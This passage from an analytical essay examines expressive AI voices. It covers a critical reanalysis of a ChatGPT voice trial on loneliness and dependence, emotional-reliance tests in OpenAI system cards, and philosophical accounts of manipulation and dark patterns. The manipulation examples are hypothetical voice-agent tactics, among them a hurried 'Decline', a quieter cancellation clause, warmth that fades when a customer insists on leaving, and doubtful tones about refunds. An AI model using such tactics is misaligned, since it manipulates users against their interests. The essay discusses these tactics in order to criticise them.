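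It's also unclear whether the signals helped. When Wei and colleagues switched off the sensing, they removed both the data and the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Those instructions might make a chatbot more persuasive even without the data. In an earlier check, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both data and instructions, and in only 15 percent when it had instructions alone. But visible adaptation isn't necessarily accurate or persuasive. The simplest control would be to keep the instructions and give the chatbot another participant's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the sensor would only be making the chatbot seem attentive.

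## Engagement and attachment to expressive voices

A voice that people enjoy may keep them talking. Engagement here means willingness to begin a conversation, continue it and return for another. A company can measure it by counting answered calls, minutes talked and repeat visits. But these counts don't measure satisfaction (how good people thought the conversation was) or benefit (whether it left them better off).

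Engagement, satisfaction and benefit to the user can differ. A customer who calls the renewal agent three times because it keeps getting the price wrong is engaged, but neither satisfied nor better off. Another customer who gets the right price in 20 seconds is satisfied with hardly any engagement. Someone who happily chats with a voice assistant until three in the morning may be worse off at work the next day.

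An expressive voice could raise engagement because lively speech is often more pleasant to listen to, as the ratings of attractiveness suggested, and people tend to continue what they enjoy. An expressive voice could also make listeners feel they have company. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while, because people feel heard. A voice that softens after bad news might strengthen that feeling, though these findings aren't about voice.

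Habit may also matter, because for most of history only people could answer in speech. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, cite research showing that people treat a voice as a cue that their conversation partner has a mind. They add that researchers need to test separately whether a voice is more human and whether it changes people's behaviour or well-being.

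### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants, all in the United States, had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

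Both voice groups used the same two voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding, and differed only in the instructions to the model. The engaging version was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral version was instructed to be formal and composed, and to keep a neutral tone whatever the user felt.

The trial measured four outcomes with questionnaires. Loneliness included feeling left out. Social contact covered how many relatives and friends people saw, could confide in or could ask for help. Emotional dependence covered distress at losing the chatbot, and problematic use included lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down.

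People spent the most time with the engaging voice, averaging 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The text figure is doubtful because the researchers had to estimate it from the messages and it is below the five-minute minimum. The comparison between the two voices is more reliable, and shows that people used the engaging one for 0.6 minutes, or 11 percent, longer each day. The trial provides little evidence about whether people would have come back by choice, since they had to return every day to get paid.

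The paper's two versions reach different conclusions about well-being. The first, from March 2025, reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but that these advantages faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. The revised version reports no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that a voice mode reduces loneliness is relying on the superseded result.

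The tables in the first version help explain why it didn't hold up. Its main analysis adjusted for the time people spent, but the type of voice had affected that time. Comparing people who spent equal time might therefore mean comparing an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not subsets matched on time spent. Hamada and Gu make the general point that adjusting for something that happens after the treatment undoes the benefit of randomisation.

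The time difference can be put back with a little arithmetic:

overall difference ≈ difference at equal time + (change in outcome per standard deviation of time × difference in time in standard deviations)

The paper's margins of error imply that the standard deviation of daily use was about 2.7 minutes, which puts the engaging-voice group about 0.7 standard deviations above the text group. The overall difference in emotional dependence is therefore −0.114 + 0.106 × 0.7, or about −0.04.

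| Outcome (scale) | Average at first measurement | Engaging voice minus text, at equal time | Engaging voice minus text, overall (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.034 | −0.01 |
| Social contact (0–5) | 3.23 | +0.030 | −0.01 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.114 | −0.04 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.041 | −0.01 |

All the overall differences are tiny. The same calculation for the neutral voice gives differences of 0.01 to 0.03 points.

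The analysis also seems to have counted every participant five times. The tables list 981 observations, but their degrees of freedom match 4,905, or five per person. If these are repeats of the same final scores, the real margins of error are about 2.2 (√5) times as large as the paper reports. The margin for emotional dependence would then be about 0.09 points, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. The first version's warning about heavy users of the neutral voice would no longer be significant either.

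Other features of the trial could have hidden an effect. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so any attachment that formed in the first few days would be part of the starting score. The analysis also includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It leaves out anyone who quit because they found the voice tiresome, which limits what the trial can show about engagement.

### Time spent and loneliness

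In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the first version's analysis, an extra 2.7 minutes of use a day was associated with scores about 0.11 points higher for emotional dependence and 0.03 points higher for loneliness, and with slightly less social contact.

This result and the finding on time don't together show that an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, because the time participants spent talking was not randomised. A participant whose best friend moved away in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this problem.

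The trial provides a rough check on whether extra minutes cause dependence. If they did so at the rate the correlation suggests, the engaging-voice group should have ended about 0.07 points more dependent than the text group, but it ended an estimated 0.04 points less dependent. Either the extra minutes did less harm than the correlation suggests, or something about the voice offset the harm. It is hard to conclude more because the measurement of text time is uncertain.

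The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and social contact both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused this.

### Expressive voice, expressive words

The engaging and neutral versions differed in words as well as tone. An AI classifier labelled 43 percent of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 29 percent for the neutral voice and 47 percent for text. People made more small talk with the engaging voice than with the neutral one and shared more facts and thoughts about themselves, but about as many feelings. The extra 0.6 minutes a day could come from the livelier intonation, the warmer wording or both. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt doesn't separate the two.

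Text produced the most emotional conversations in the trial, possibly because typing is more private, so people could mention a painful subject even on a bus.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, on 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers detected their cue 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

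The most likely explanation for the contrast is that people outside the trial choose whether to type or speak. They type when they want help with a spreadsheet, and some speak when they want company. The studies also counted cues differently. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation if a single message contained the cue, which makes long conversations more likely to count, while Fang and colleagues calculated the share of messages that contained it.

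Prosody doesn't seem to be the main cause. Conversations in ChatGPT's older voice mode, which read out written replies, had slightly more emotional cues on average than those in the newer speech-to-speech mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not have been used to the newer mode yet.

Engagement also includes whether people come back. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whom the same 981 participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent over the month. This figure combines text and voice users, so it isn't evidence that a voice creates the preference. The rise occurred among people who had discussed personal or freely chosen topics, but not among those who had discussed impersonal ones.

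### Enjoyment and security risks

An enjoyable voice might also make people less careful. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, a University of Kansas news article from October 2026, describes a survey by Andrew Chen's team of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it.

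Human-likeness was related to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, with little direct connection. The relationship was also curved, with perceived risk falling faster as people became more comfortable. Chen's explanation is that people can't easily inspect the technology, so they judge it by their feelings and "kind of forget about" the risk.

This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The team used structural equation modelling, in which researchers specify which variables affect which others, usually by assumption, and software estimates how strong each link would have to be to reproduce the correlations in the data.

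Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-likeness and enjoyment have a correlation of 0.5, and enjoyment and perceived risk one of −0.4. If human-likeness affects perceived risk only through enjoyment, then in a simple linear model their correlation should be

0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2

But reversing both arrows predicts the same −0.2. People who feel safe might enjoy the assistant more, and people who enjoy it might describe it as more humanlike. Enjoyment could also cause both of the other answers. All three models fit equally well, so fit can't show which is right.

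The participants were also current users, so people who had already quit over security worries were left out. Chen's idea of human-likeness includes appearance and personality as well as voice, so the result isn't specific to prosody. The title's claim that humanlike design "helps users disregard security risks" goes further than the evidence.

An experiment could settle which way the influence runs by randomly assigning people an assistant that says the same words in either a flat or an expressive voice. After a few weeks, the assistant would ask for access to their contacts or bank account, and the researchers would count how many people in each group agreed. They would also need to know how risky the request actually was, because a voice that calms an exaggerated fear helps the user.

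### What OpenAI has said about reliance

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-4o, a safety report on the model, that some early testers used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes this passage and describes the company's concern about emotional dependence.

In November 2024, OpenAI surveyed users of its newer voice mode and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from especially heavy users. Phang and colleagues report that heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The respondents may not have been typical, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared on the website, while the voice mode had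 launched first on phones.

OpenAI later began testing its models for emotional reliance before release. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company says reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. In the new "emotional reliance" test, an AI model checks whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The test covers only the chatbot's replies, so it doesn't measure how many people have become attached.

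OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) applies such a test to GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex voice model. OpenAI prioritised emotional reliance, along with sexual content and self-harm, based on early attempts to provoke bad behaviour. On difficult examples from real voice conversations, the model scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the previous voice model. OpenAI calls this a slight regression that isn't statistically significant.

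If the score is the share of acceptable replies, failures rose by half, from 12 to 18 percent. A test would need about 550 examples per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that size, or fewer if both models answered the same examples. The examples should also have favoured the new model, since OpenAI picked cases that the old one handled badly. However, the new model did at least as well as the old one on a separate set of artificial prompts. The evidence therefore doesn't show that GPT-Live encourages more reliance, but a "not significant" result is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

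OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings for this test, and the card doesn't mention grading the model's tone. That is a gap, because "I'm glad you called" can sound polite or romantic depending on how it is spoken. On the day it published the card, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live would make talking with AI feel much more like a real conversation. A better test would have listeners rate how intimate the replies sound, with a flat reading of the same words for comparison.

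### Who needs an expressive voice

Flat speech has risks too. A person who can't see a screen loses the headings, bold type and paragraph breaks that organise a page, and intonation can replace some of them. A pause shows where a section ends, and emphasis shows which of two similar prices is new. A monotone may also tire someone who listens for several hours a day, making them more likely to miss things.

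This supports using expression to convey meaning and letting the listener control it. Experienced users of screen readers often listen to very fast speech, where clarity matters more than warmth. Someone listening to a tax form probably wants good phrasing, but not a voice that sounds sad when the session ends. Developers can use emphasis and pauses without simulating affection.

For isolated people, a voice's warmth may be the benefit. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) is mainly about risks, but it accepts that a patient, always-available companion could support people with depression or anxiety. It also describes ElliQ, a robot that helps older people make video calls and send messages to their families. A friendly voice that persuades a lonely man to call his daughter increases both his engagement with the robot and his contact with people.

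Research on loneliness gives this case some support. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met in person first. A chatbot may therefore help more than spending the evening alone, but less than getting to know someone new. How much an expressive voice would change either result is unknown.

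### Telling benefit from dependence

A questionnaire alone can't show which of these a voice provides. One statement on the dependence scale in Fang and colleagues' trial is "I always need the chatbot to be available". A blind person who uses a voice assistant to read the post could agree strongly, and so could someone who can't sleep without hearing the assistant's voice. The statements about problematic use are more informative because they cover failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and neglected activities.

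Researchers could also first ask people how long they want to talk, then randomly assign them a flat or expressive voice that says the same words. If both groups run over by the same amount, expressiveness isn't the reason. If the expressive group runs over by more and later regrets it, the expressive voice has raised engagement against people's own wishes. If people are still glad of the extra time a month later, it looks more like a benefit.

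To learn what the extra time does, an experimenter has to randomise usage time too, for example by limiting some people to 10 minutes a day and others to 40. A group without a chatbot would show how loneliness changes without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group, assigning people for three weeks to either Replika, a companion chatbot, or an activity without AI. Records of calls and meetings, collected with consent, would be better evidence of social contact than people's memories.

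Another useful test would be to take the expressive voice away for a week. If people miss it a little but see their friends as usual, it was probably just a pleasant addition. If they become much lonelier than they were before they used it, that suggests dependence. Distress alone wouldn't suggest dependence, because people also get upset when they lose a useful aid. Replacing the expressive voice with a flat one that still did all the practical tasks would help separate the loss of company from the loss of help.

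All these tests need to measure more than the average effect, because a large effect on a few users barely changes the average. Suppose an expressive voice raises the emotional dependence of 2 percent of users by 2 points out of 5 and has no effect on anybody else. Among a million users, 20,000 would become more dependent, but the average would rise by only 0.04 points (0.02 × 2), less than half the probable margin of error in Fang and colleagues' trial.

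## When persuasive voice design is manipulation

Suppose the renewal company finds that 45 percent of undecided customers stay after hearing a gentle voice, compared with 40 percent after hearing the old one. These figures don't show whether the company has served the extra customers well or manipulated them. That depends on how the voice changed their minds and what the company was trying to do. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters more.

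In *Manipulation*, Sunstein distinguishes manipulation from coercion, lying and deception. Coercion involves force or the threat of it. Lying means stating something one doesn't believe so that somebody else will believe it. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, with or without a false statement. Using a gentle voice to read out the right price and date need not involve any of the three.

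The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Someone can therefore call a doctor's soothing tone manipulative and still approve of it.

### Four definitions

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. By this definition, a company manipulates a customer if

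1. it influences what the customer does, and
2. the influence doesn't pass through the customer's deliberation.

Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, with an unseen message making them buy a drink without thinking. A voice on a renewal call hardly ever works like that, because the customer hears the price, thinks about it at least briefly and says yes or no. The second condition could be loosened to cover any non-rational influence on deliberation. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to cover dressing up for a job interview. It would also cover every pleasant voice, including one that reads bedtime stories. So the definition includes either almost no voice design or nearly all of it.

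The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum focus on awareness instead. In their 2019 definition, which the encyclopedia calls especially influential, manipulation is hidden influence. A company manipulates a customer if

1. it deliberately influences the customer's decision,
2. the customer isn't aware of the influence, and
3. the customer couldn't easily become aware of it.

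Hidden influences often exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, such as a habit of taking the easier option. The definition is hard to apply to a voice, because a customer can hear that a voice is gentle without knowing that the company tried five voices and kept the one that led to the fewest cancellations. Whether this makes the influence hidden depends on what she can reasonably assume. Most people expect a company to choose a pleasant voice, just as it chooses pleasant music for its shops, and they can allow for that. But few would expect the company to make the voice say "Decline" 20 percent faster than "Accept", or sound like their own.

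Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, Zaire, a marketing expert about to turn 30, sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She understands the targeting and the profit motive behind it, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. If two customers got the same sales call and only one recognised the technique, it would be odd to call the company's conduct manipulative towards only the other. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests that teaching customers to listen more carefully is a good remedy, even though the company could carry on as before.

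A defender of the definition could reply that a practice is manipulative whenever the company should expect its method to stay hidden, whether or not a particular customer notices it. This reply addresses the case of the two customers but not that of Zaire.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the target's state of mind. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. To act manipulatively is to try to move somebody's levers further from those settings than they already are. The ideals are Noggle's, and the examples apply them to voices:

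| State of mind | Ideal | A delivery that could push a customer away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | True, and in the person's attention when relevant | A firm tone for a price from an old record, or a "cancel" that is easy to miss |
| Desire | In line with what the person thinks they have most reason to do | A delighted tone for an upgrade that the customer has just said she can't afford |
| Emotion | Appropriate to the facts, and directing attention to what matters most | Urgency when nothing is about to happen |

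Noggle lists "certain tones of voice", along with leading questions and loaded language, as ways to create an impression without asserting anything. By this definition, whether a tone is manipulative depends on the facts. An urgent renewal notice is appropriate on Thursday evening, when the customer has only a few hours left to cancel. Playing her the same recording three weeks earlier would be an attempt to make her worry for no good reason.

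*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this "trickery" account the most influential one but argues that it fails. Pressure is a known difficulty for the account. An agent that asks "Are you sure?" four times in a stern voice may make a customer eager to get off the phone while leaving their beliefs accurate. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation. In an early example by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because resisting the doctor would be awkward.

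Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. A person or company, M, acts manipulatively towards S if and only if

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A company that tests five voices, keeps the one that gets the most renewals, and considers nothing else meets both conditions. This is true even if it tells customers about the tests and most of them are right to renew, because the company doesn't care whether the voice helps them see any good reasons they have for renewing.

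The method doesn't have to make people reflect. Klenk criticises an earlier definition by Sunstein, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. People often have good reasons to act without reflecting. When a pedestrian is about to step in front of a bus, a sharp "Stop!" reveals a reason to stop, mostly through its prosody.

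Klenk's definition has the strange consequence that two identical-sounding calls can differ in whether they are manipulative. If two companies put the same pause before the price, one to help customers take in the number and the other only because it sells, only the second is manipulating people. In practice, there is usually evidence of a company's motive. A company that cares whether customers understand the price will have asked some of them afterwards what it was. If a company's test reports contain only renewal rates, that is good evidence that it cares only about sales.

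The definition is also very broad and probably covers most advertising jingles. Klenk can accept this because manipulation in this sense isn't always wrong. Parents often steer small children without trying to reveal reasons to them, and Klenk suspects this is often permissible.

### Testing the argument

Many worries about voices that companies tune for trust combine parts of these accounts. Put as an argument, they look like this:

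1. The prosody changes customers' decisions.
2. It gives them no reason for those decisions.
3. They don't notice its effect.
4. The change serves the seller.
5. Therefore, the company is manipulating its customers.

The conclusion follows only if every influence with these four features is manipulation, which is doubtful. The smell from a bakery's open door can have all four, and few people would call it manipulation unless the baker was deliberately pumping the smell into the street.

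The experiments on purchases and consent gave mixed evidence that a voice affects decisions. Even a company that knows the average effect of its voice can't tell which customers it affected. In the example of the gentle voice, 45 of every 100 undecided customers stayed. Assuming the voice put nobody off, 40 of them would have stayed anyway, so it made the difference for 5 of the 45, or one in nine. No individual customer can show that she was one of them, although the company knows that it changed thousands of decisions. This is a problem for definitions of manipulation that require a successful influence on a particular person. Noggle and Klenk define manipulative action by what the influencer is trying to do, so a voice that had no effect could still count as manipulative.

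Prosody can sometimes give listeners reasons. Emphasis can draw attention to the fact a customer asked about, and a hesitation can be evidence that the price needs checking, if the designer has tied it to the system's real confidence. A pleasant voice is a good reason to buy an audiobook, because the customer will spend ten hours listening to it, but it has no bearing on whether a broadband plan is worth forty dollars a month. Similarly, a trustworthy tone gives customers no reason to trust an offer if the company uses that tone whether or not the offer deserves trust.

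Listeners are only partly unaware of the influence. In the shopping experiments, participants often recognised the tone but rarely suspected that it had a purpose. Influence that people don't notice can also be innocent. Klenk mentions a patient who doesn't attend to what a nurse is doing during an operation. The nurse isn't manipulating the patient or trying to hide anything.

Serving the seller doesn't make an influence manipulative either, since honest advertising does that too. An influence that benefits the customer can still be unacceptable. According to the encyclopedia, people who agree that a well-meant influence benefits its target still argue about whether it is manipulative. A conflict of interest is mainly a warning sign, because a company that earns money from renewals has little incentive to find out whether its customers have good reasons to renew.

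A better argument would keep only the effect on decisions. A company is manipulating customers if it chooses a vocal delivery to change their decisions and doesn't care whether the delivery does so by helping them see what is at stake. This is essentially Klenk's definition, and people can test a company's conduct against it.

One test is to compare customers who have good reasons to stay with customers who don't. Suppose the gentle voice raises renewals from 80 to 84 percent among people who use the service every week, and from 20 to 30 percent among people who haven't opened it for six months. If the voice worked by making the choice clearer, more of the inactive customers should have cancelled, or at least no fewer. A larger gain among the people with the least reason to stay suggests that the voice works in some other way. The test is imperfect because people can sensibly pay for things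 they rarely use, such as roadside assistance. But a company that keeps the voice after seeing such results can hardly say it is trying to help customers decide.

### Objections

Every voice has some pitch and pace, so a company can't avoid influencing listeners, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Defenders of nudges point out that doctors can't avoid it either, because they have to describe an operation's risk as a survival rate or a death rate, or mention one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

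Another problem with the objection is that presenting the options evenly doesn't require a neutral voice. No voice is neutral, but a company can have its voice say "Accept" and "Decline" at the same pace and volume, and state the price as clearly as the benefits. If it must use one pace for the whole call, it can choose one that lets most customers repeat the terms correctly afterwards.

Human salespeople also smile, soften their voices and sound more confident than they are, so the problem isn't unique to machines. But some salespeople are manipulative, so the comparison doesn't excuse either of them. The more interesting question is whether automation makes the problem worse.

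Scale multiplies the harm without changing what kind of act it is. More importantly, it helps the seller learn what works. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent takes about 3,000 calls. A salesperson making 40 calls a day would need 75 working days, and couldn't keep everything else about the calls the same. An AI agent that can hold a thousand five-minute calls at once would need 15 minutes. Over a year, a company could test hundreds of small changes and keep those that increase sales. A salesperson's charm is crude compared with a voice refined this way, and customers have had a lifetime to get used to that charm.

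Salespeople also get tired, and some have a conscience. One who hears that a caller is confused might stop the pitch or say that the cheaper plan would be enough. A voice agent doesn't tire, and it stops only where somebody has built in a limit. However, a developer can make an agent accept the first "no" every time, while a salesperson on commission may ignore her conscience to pay the rent. The lack of natural limits is therefore a reason to require artificial ones, but it doesn't make every persuasive agent manipulative.

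Customers may also be less wary of a machine in some settings than in others. *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, quotes the researcher Michael Twidale, who says that people expect a sales pitch on a shopping site but may not be on their guard elsewhere. A customer who answers a renewal call knows that somebody wants her money, but she may not consider that possibility when the assistant that sets her kitchen timer recommends a brand of flour.

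A slower, clearer, better-phrased voice often helps people reason, so the argument can't apply to all voice design. But a voice can also make some facts clearer than others. Sunstein's test cases include a property company that gets tenants to focus on the rent and overlook high charges for electricity, water and repairs. A voice could do something similar by pausing after the rent and hurrying through the charges. In another of his cases, a political advertisement sets accurate quotations, taken out of context, to terrifying music. A frightening tone of voice could have the same effect. In both cases, the listener might understand every word and still get a distorted idea of what matters.

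Finally, noticing a persuasive tone may not be enough for a customer to correct for its influence, because she would also have to know how strong it is. The company has measured the effect on thousands of calls, while she has only a feeling that the voice is rather soothing. She might resist too little, or become so suspicious that she turns down a good offer. This weakens the best defence of the view that manipulation must be hidden, which is that a customer who notices the tone and renews anyway seems to have made her own choice, since she could take the influence into account. Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

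### Nudges and dark patterns

A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, is a subtle and deliberate influence that leads people to make better choices without forcing them. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging customers. Dark patterns usually lead people to make worse choices. *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces* (Owens, Gunawan and colleagues, 2022) defines them as interface features that may trick or mislead users into behaviour that often benefits the company more than the user. In the *Communications of the ACM* article, Luis Leiva, a co-author of the experiment with two meals and two voices, calls dark patterns a threat to "user agency and freedom of choice".

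These definitions differ mainly in who benefits. How the influence works is a separate question, and the same method can appear in both:

| | Good for the customer | Good for the company at the customer's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the choice clearer | A pause after "Decline", so that people notice they can refuse | A clear, accurate pitch for a plan that the customer doesn't need |
| Works whether or not the choice is clear | A stern voice that gets a smoker to book a check-up | A hurried "Decline" |

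The pause is a nudge that few people would object to, and the hurried "Decline" is a dark pattern. The accurate sales pitch may be motivated by greed, but it is ordinary selling and leaves the customer able to judge the offer. Philosophers argue about nudges like the stern voice and, according to the encyclopedia, haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

A company can always defend a dark pattern as a nudge by claiming that customers are better off with the service. This defense is weakest when a customer has already said what she wants, for example by phoning to cancel.

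The definitions also differ on intent. A nudge is deliberate, but Owens and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern even if it misleads people unintentionally, through the designer's habits or mistaken assumptions.

The six researchers, who had studied deceptive design and related subjects, listed features that could make dark patterns more harmful in speech than on a screen. One is that a voice can vary its tone and volume. A smart speaker can say one option loudly and clearly and the other quietly or quickly, just as a cookie banner can show the most intrusive option in large print and the least intrusive in small, pale letters.

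They also tested this idea on users. In one scenario, a user asks to cancel a premium membership. The assistant lists the benefits of membership and says that the user can keep them by saying "nevermind" or leave by saying "Voice Assistant please cancel my premium membership." One version of the reply stays at the same volume throughout, while the other gives the cancellation instruction much more quietly. The researchers considered only the second version deceptive.

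The survey had 93 participants, all smart-speaker users in the United States, who each rated three of twelve scenarios. The paper reports percentages for these two versions that match the following counts out of 24:

| Rating | Quiet cancellation instruction | Even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Very unproblematic | 3 | 4 |
| Unproblematic | 6 | 8 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 |
| Problematic | 7 | 4 |
| Very problematic | 2 | 2 |

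Nine people objected when the instruction was quiet and six when its volume was even, a difference that could easily be chance. The even version drew more objections than any other scenario the researchers had labelled not deceptive. The list of benefits, or having to say seven words to leave and only one to stay, may have bothered people more than the volume did.

Some participants did hear the change. One complained that the assistant "spoke more quietly when actually explaining how to cancel", and another wasn't sure whether the change was deliberate. A third found the scenario very unproblematic because they could understand the assistant. A fourth found it a bit pushy but thought that was normal when cancelling a subscription.

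Across all the scenarios that the researchers considered deceptive, 41 percent of ratings were "problematic" or "very problematic", compared with 8 percent for the other scenarios. So the researchers and the users largely agreed about which designs were worse, but users were much more tolerant. This doesn't show that the researchers were too strict, because people who didn't notice the quieter instruction can't have approved of it, and users rated how problematic the scenarios were, not how manipulative.

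The tolerance exposes a weakness in defining manipulation as hidden influence, because whether influence is hidden depends on what people expect. If every company played its cancellation instructions quietly, customers would come to expect it, and the influence would be less hidden but no fairer.

Participants also heard attitude in a scenario where Owens and colleagues hadn't tried to use tone. When the assistant offered to report the weather itself "without using that app", one person called it sassy and another thought the words "that app" sounded almost resentful. A designer who checks only the acoustic settings may therefore miss an attitude that comes from the wording.

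### Hard cases

Suppose an emergency agent tells people in a burning building, in a calm, level voice, to take the stairs on the left. This may not be manipulation by Noggle's definition, even though fear is appropriate in a fire and the voice calms people down. Noggle holds that emotions should direct attention to what matters most. Panic can draw people's attention to the smoke when they need to look for the stairs, so a calm voice may move them closer to that ideal.

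A calm tone becomes manipulative if the operator uses it to suggest that there is no danger. The operator may have a very good reason, such as preventing a deadly crush at the door. One common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If that view is right, the operator may use the misleading voice to save lives, but should use a calm voice that is honest about the danger if it would save as many.

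Speaking slowly and clearly to an older customer is good service if it helps her understand. But a company might use a slow voice because it has found that older people agree more often when the agent speaks slowly. To check whether the slow voice improves understanding, the company can ask customers to repeat the terms. Suppose the share who know both the price and how to cancel rises from 60 to 85 percent with the slow voice, and renewals rise too. The extra renewals could well come from better understanding. If the share stays at 60 percent and renewals still rise, the slow voice is probably persuading people in some other way. The company also has to guess who is old, and a healthy 75-year-old may find the slow voice insulting. It can avoid guessing by asking every customer whether the pace is comfortable.

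A warm voice on a cancellation line is harder to judge. A customer cancelling because she has lost her job may be embarrassed, and warmth makes the call easier. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose view the encyclopedia describes, would count even this as manipulation, but a harmless kind that makes social life run more smoothly. The same warmth can also make a customer feel guilty about leaving. That guilt is misplaced, because she is entitled to cancel and isn't ending a friendship with anyone at the company.

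The most important test is whether the agent's warmth depends on the customer's answer. Noggle retells a story about students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. An agent that sounds warm when a customer hesitates and cool when she insists on leaving would be using the same technique. A company can check for this by comparing recordings of calls with customers who stayed and customers who left. The warmth is more likely to be courtesy if the agent sounds as warm at the end of a call as it did at the start.

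The hurried "Decline" is the easiest case to condemn, even though the consent experiment left its effect uncertain. It makes one option less prominent and gives the customer no information. It is hard to think of an honest reason for it, since a company that wanted a shorter call could speed up both words. If the hurrying has no effect, the company has only attempted manipulation by the hidden-influence definition, but by Noggle's and Klenk's definitions the attempt itself is manipulative action. The company's decision would be just as objectionable if the effect turned out to be the opposite of what it expected.

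Whether a hesitant tone misleads customers about refunds depends on how often refunds are granted. Suppose a customer asks for her money back and the agent replies, "You can... apply for a refund," with a pause and a doubtful rise at the end. The sentence is true, but she concludes that applying is probably a waste of time. If the company grants 40 percent of requests like hers, the doubt is reasonable and may save her some trouble. If it grants 95 percent, the tone creates a false impression, much as an insinuation would. An auditor could compare how hesitant the agent sounds about each kind of request with how often those requests succeed. An agent that sounds doubtful about refunds and certain about upgrades, when both nearly always go through, is favouring the company.

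In the last case, software generates 40 readings of the renewal notice, tries them on customers and keeps the one that gets the most renewals. In that reading, the voice gets quieter on "unless you cancel before then". No person planned this, and the software has no intentions of the ordinary human kind.

The encyclopedia sets out several possible responses. One is that manipulation doesn't require intention, so the software manipulates customers. Another is that manipulation does require intention, so there is none here, however bad the result. Some philosophers take a middle position and call such influence manipulation in a looser sense. Others look at how much care went into the system, which seems the best approach to the renewal notice. The company did intend to raise renewals, and it set up a process that would reward any way of doing so, including making the right to cancel harder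 to hear. That fits Klenk's definition even though nobody chose the quiet ending. It also fits the philosopher Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulation can consist of wanting somebody to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it.

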